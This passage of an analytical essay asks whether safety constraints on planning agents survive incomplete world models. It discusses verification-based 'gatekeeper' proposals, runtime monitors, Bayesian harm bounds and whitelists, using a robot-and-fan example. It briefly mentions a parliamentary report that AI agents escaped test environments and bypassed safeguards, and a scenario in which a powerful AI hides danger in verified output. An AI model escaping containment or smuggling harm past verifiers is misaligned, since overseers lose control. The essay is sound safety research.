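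The argument does not count against hard constraints in a closed domain, such as tic-tac-toe or the original five-room model. It also does not show that every plan substituted for a blocked one is harmful. When the modeller first blocked the direct route, the fastest alternative was the harmless detour.

Setting a boundary for a learned agent does not ensure that the agent stays inside it. The UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents have broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards.

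### Six ways to leave something out

Klassen and colleagues list six situations in which someone gives a planner an incomplete goal. All six can also lead to an incomplete safety rule:

| Situation | In the laboratory | More likely with a learned model? |
|---|---|---|
| The author doesn't realize that a side effect is possible | nobody thinks about where the fan blows the dust | yes, because building a model by hand forces people to think about the domain |
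| The author misunderstands what a fluent refers to | `dirty` is true only above five grams of dust | yes |
| The author doesn't know which fluents exist | the model has a fluent for airborne dust, but the author never uses it | yes |
| The vocabulary can't express the side effect | there is no fluent for the floor | it depends on the size of the learned vocabulary |
| The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible | the model predicts that all dust stays in A | not assessed |
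| The author expects the planner to use common sense | the owner writes a rule about the robot and expects it to cover crates and dust | yes, if more untrained people use planners |

In the fifth situation, a complete rule would not be enough. If the model predicts that the dust stays in A, a planner with a rule against dust on the laboratory floor will still use the fan.

A learned model can also help, because one built for general use may have a fluent for dust on the floor that no modeller would have written for a delivery task. The planner can then detect the change even though no rule mentions it, and avoid it by keeping the number of changed fluents small. Klassen and colleagues point out that this works only if learning programs record more effects than the task requires.

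However, with a vocabulary of ten thousand fluents, an author is more likely to miss the relevant one, and a count of changes will include many that nobody cares about.

Klassen and colleagues also mention planners that offer several different plans and let the user choose. A user who knows what the fan does can reject that plan even if the model has no fluent for dust. But this takes time, and it doesn't help if the user is as unaware of the dust as the modeller was.

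### Side effects that appear after deployment

Some side effects appear only when people use a system in new surroundings. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor in South Korea. This problem emerged only after the manufacturer's robots reached homes in Asia.

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) regard incomplete models as inevitable because nobody can list every precondition and indirect effect, and designers have limited information about where people will use the system. In their main example, a robot pushes a box across a rug and dirties it. The robot's model includes everything that affects the delivery time, but not the effect on the rug.

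Their robot learns a penalty for side effects from human feedback or its own exploration, then plans again. Its task has priority, and a slack parameter limits how much performance it may give up to avoid side effects. Suppose the task is to reach C quickly and the direct route takes 10 minutes. With a slack of 5 minutes, the robot can take a 15-minute route that protects the laboratory. With a slack of 4 minutes, it has to go through B while dirty.

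Saisubramanian and colleagues' method puts the task ahead of avoiding side effects, so they limit it to effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. The robot also learns about an effect only after causing it, for example by dirtying a rug, unless a person foresees the effect and disapproves of the action beforehand.

### A world model that overestimates what can happen

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an architecture that resembles a planner with a plan validator. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible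 outcomes.

This overestimation is the proposal's best answer to incomplete knowledge. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that correctly predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting its exact value. A modeller who cannot calculate air currents could similarly specify that the fan may blow dust into any adjoining room with an open door. The verifier must check all these outcomes, so it rejects any plan that uses the fan in A while the door to B is open.

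This relaxes premise 4 of the closed-domain argument, the correctness of the action model. The model only has to include the real outcome among the possible ones, not predict which one will occur. Modellers can treat an uncertain initial state and outside events in the same way, which relaxes premises 3 and 5. But the verifier also rejects harmless plans. If dust reaches B only when the ventilation is running, the robot still can't use the fan when the ventilation is off.

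The modeller must also know that fans move dust. To cover completely unknown effects, the model would have to allow anything to happen after any action, and then no plan would pass. The overestimate for the fan is simple and useful, but it is possible only because someone has already identified the danger. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers it "risible" to claim that useful overestimates are feasible at all, which seems too strong given the fan example.

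Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably satisfies the specification in the model satisfies it in reality over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. In an open-ended domain, ε must include the probability of effects nobody has thought of. Past errors are a poor guide to how often such effects will occur after the technician fits another tool.

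Some critics say the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a planner needs to predict only what matters for its goal. To use the fan, it has to predict that the robot will be clean, but it doesn't have to predict where the dust will land.

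### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their guarantee covered bugs in the code, not the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions.

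Predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would be much harder. Dickson argues that it would require simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. The initial data would also be missing, since mapping one millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes.

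Ammann answers that a safety check doesn't need such a simulation. It could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and test whether any pair could let the virus into a cell. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone. She accepts that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers the biology needed for such proposals wildly beyond the state of the art.

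Even a perfect test of this kind would cover only one route to harm. Dickson notes that someone could also insert a harmful sequence directly into a human cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A rule about viral entry does not cover that, just as a rule about a dirty robot does not cover dust from a fan.

Dickson also criticizes the promise of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal does not depend on such a rate, because the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm.

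A further objection is that the buyer of a machine with a safety proof cannot easily tell whether the proof describes that machine. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, but acknowledges that this requires hardware nobody has tampered with.

To protect against errors in the model, Ammann would add a runtime monitor that compares observations with predictions and switches to a simple backup controller if they differ. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still restore safety after the next step or two, which is easier than proving a long plan safe. The safety guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor tests whether the model still fits, which answers a commenter's objection that a real guarantee would make the monitor pointless. However, the monitor cannot detect the dust without a sensor for the laboratory floor.

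Ammann also considers a powerful AI system that hides something dangerous in a solution that passes verification. She proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the system can only return it or decline to answer. This stops the system from choosing among several acceptable plans, but it doesn't remove loopholes. If the model contains the fan but not the dust, the only fastest plan uses the fan.

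### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Ammann quotes, objects that safety in an open world "cannot be proved", because a proof would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. Ammann replies that a guarantee can concern particular states to avoid in a particular context, rather than safety in general. She considers the approach suitable for domains that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but does not recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain.

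The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through a £59 million programme, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that Dalrymple launched the programme and that Ammann has since replaced him as director. The original plan, published in 2024, was to demonstrate AI systems with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical domains, in order to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

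The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that it stopped selecting teams to develop specialized AI for this work because general models were likely to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 the £18 million set aside for that work had gone to tools for formal modelling and verification, and that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and ends in late 2027.

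Software is a promising place to start because people define what each instruction does, so a model of a program can be nearly complete. In an earlier American programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Ammann notes that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

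### Estimating harm under many theories

A planner can also consider many world models at once. Dalrymple and colleagues outline an approach associated with Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher and one of their co-authors. A Bayesian predictor assigns each theory T about the world a probability P(T | D), given the data D observed so far. The probability that an action *a* causes harm is then

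P(harm | *a*, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(harm | *a*, T),

where the sum runs over all theories. The system could refuse any action for which this exceeds a set limit.

Suppose there are two equally likely theories about the fan. Under one, all the dust stays in A. Under the other, some of it reaches the laboratory in one use out of five. The initial estimate of harm is 10%, so a system with a 1% limit refuses to use the fan. If engineers try it in a replica of the rooms and find no dust in the replica laboratory after *n* uses, the probability of the second theory falls to

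0.8ⁿ / (1 + 0.8ⁿ).

After 14 clean uses, the probability of the second theory is 4.2%. The estimated risk of harm is one-fifth of that, or 0.8%, so the system allows the fan. But if the second theory is true, the real risk is still 20%. A more cautious system could use the highest risk under any theory with a probability of at least 1%, and would then allow the fan only after 21 clean uses. Its estimate is an upper bound on the real risk as long as the correct theory is still among those it considers.

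This replaces premise 4 with the weaker assumption that the correct action model is one of many candidates. The theories can also include outside events, which relaxes premise 5. But someone has to collect data and check for harm, and the system may refuse useful actions until there is enough evidence.

In an open-ended world, the list of theories may be incomplete. Suppose the fan blows dust into a ventilation duct, and the dust falls into the laboratory a week later. If no theory mentions the duct, this possibility has a probability of zero, and no amount of data can raise it. An engineer who inspects the replica right after each use will also never see the dust.

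In principle, the list could include every theory that a computer program can express. However, Dalrymple and colleagues note that exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable, so they propose approximating it with neural networks and sampling. These approximations should get closer to the correct probabilities with more computation. Ammann acknowledges that this does not make any particular estimate trustworthy, because the approximation may have missed a whole group of plausible theories. The theory about the duct could be among those missed.

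### Refusing what is unfamiliar

*Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends letting an AI system choose only from approved strategies, instead of from everything that isn't banned. With such a whitelist, nobody has to foresee the particular harm. A list of the building's original eleven actions excludes the fan without anyone having to suspect a problem, as a ban on the fan would require.

If the executor enforces the list, this restores premise 6, that the robot can do only the listed actions. It also supports premise 4 if people approve an action only after testing it. Safe action model learning and some latent safety filters follow the same principle.

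An agent can be equally cautious about what it changes. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) for an agent that is unsure which features of its surroundings it may alter. The agent first treats all uncertain features as locked and looks for a way to complete its task without changing them. If there is none, it asks a person which ones it may change. In a later version, the agent stops if it can't avoid side effects.

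This kind of caution still depends on the vocabulary, because the agent can lock only the features in its model. If the model has no feature for the laboratory floor, the agent has nothing to lock and no reason to ask about the floor.

Approved actions can also have new effects in new circumstances. Moving from C to B is on the robot's list, but if someone has spilled oil in C, the wheels will carry the oil into the laboratory. If the operator approved each action only for tested circumstances, the robot would almost always be in an untested one, because even thirty yes-or-no features allow over a billion combinations. To be useful, the robot has to ignore some differences between situations, and someone has to judge which ones are harmless.

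The agent is therefore much less useful where conditions change often. People have to answer its questions, and it makes no progress while it waits. If the agent is a robot making an urgent delivery, the delay can itself cause harm.

### Keeping the domain closed

Engineers can instead limit what the planner encounters. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task, rather than as a single agent with open-ended goals. A delivery service for the building would cover five rooms, with a fixed set of actions and no means of installing new tools. When someone adds a fan, the delivery service becomes a different service, and engineers have to recheck the model and the rule before using it.

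People can also change the surroundings, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping. Amazon, for example, covered skylights and repositioned air conditioning units to help its warehouse robots work better. The same approach can prevent side effects, including some the robot could not avoid in the original environment.

The building's owners could install an airtight door between A and B that opens only when a scanner finds no dirt on the robot or in the air around it. Because the door physically blocks dust, it would keep the fan's dust out of the laboratory even if the planner's model had no fluent for dust. The door's designers would still have to think of airborne dirt.

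Closing the domain in these ways can restore premises 2, 4, 5 and 6 together, because it limits what can happen to what a model can cover. It comes closest to the original guarantee but gives up the most flexibility. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks what fraction of economically valuable work AI could still do if it were limited to tasks that people can formally verify. The post gives no estimate, but Ammann argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of work if AI makes each one cheap to build. Hatfield-Dodds supports building verified tools but considers them uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI.

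Combining services can also open the domain again. Suppose a cleaning service may use the fan in A only after checking that the door to B is closed, and a ventilation service opens doors whenever the air is stale. If the ventilation service opens the door while dust is still in the air, the laboratory gets dirty even though both services followed their rules. To prevent this, someone has to model the two together. Twenty services form 190 pairs, and some problems may arise only when three or more interact.
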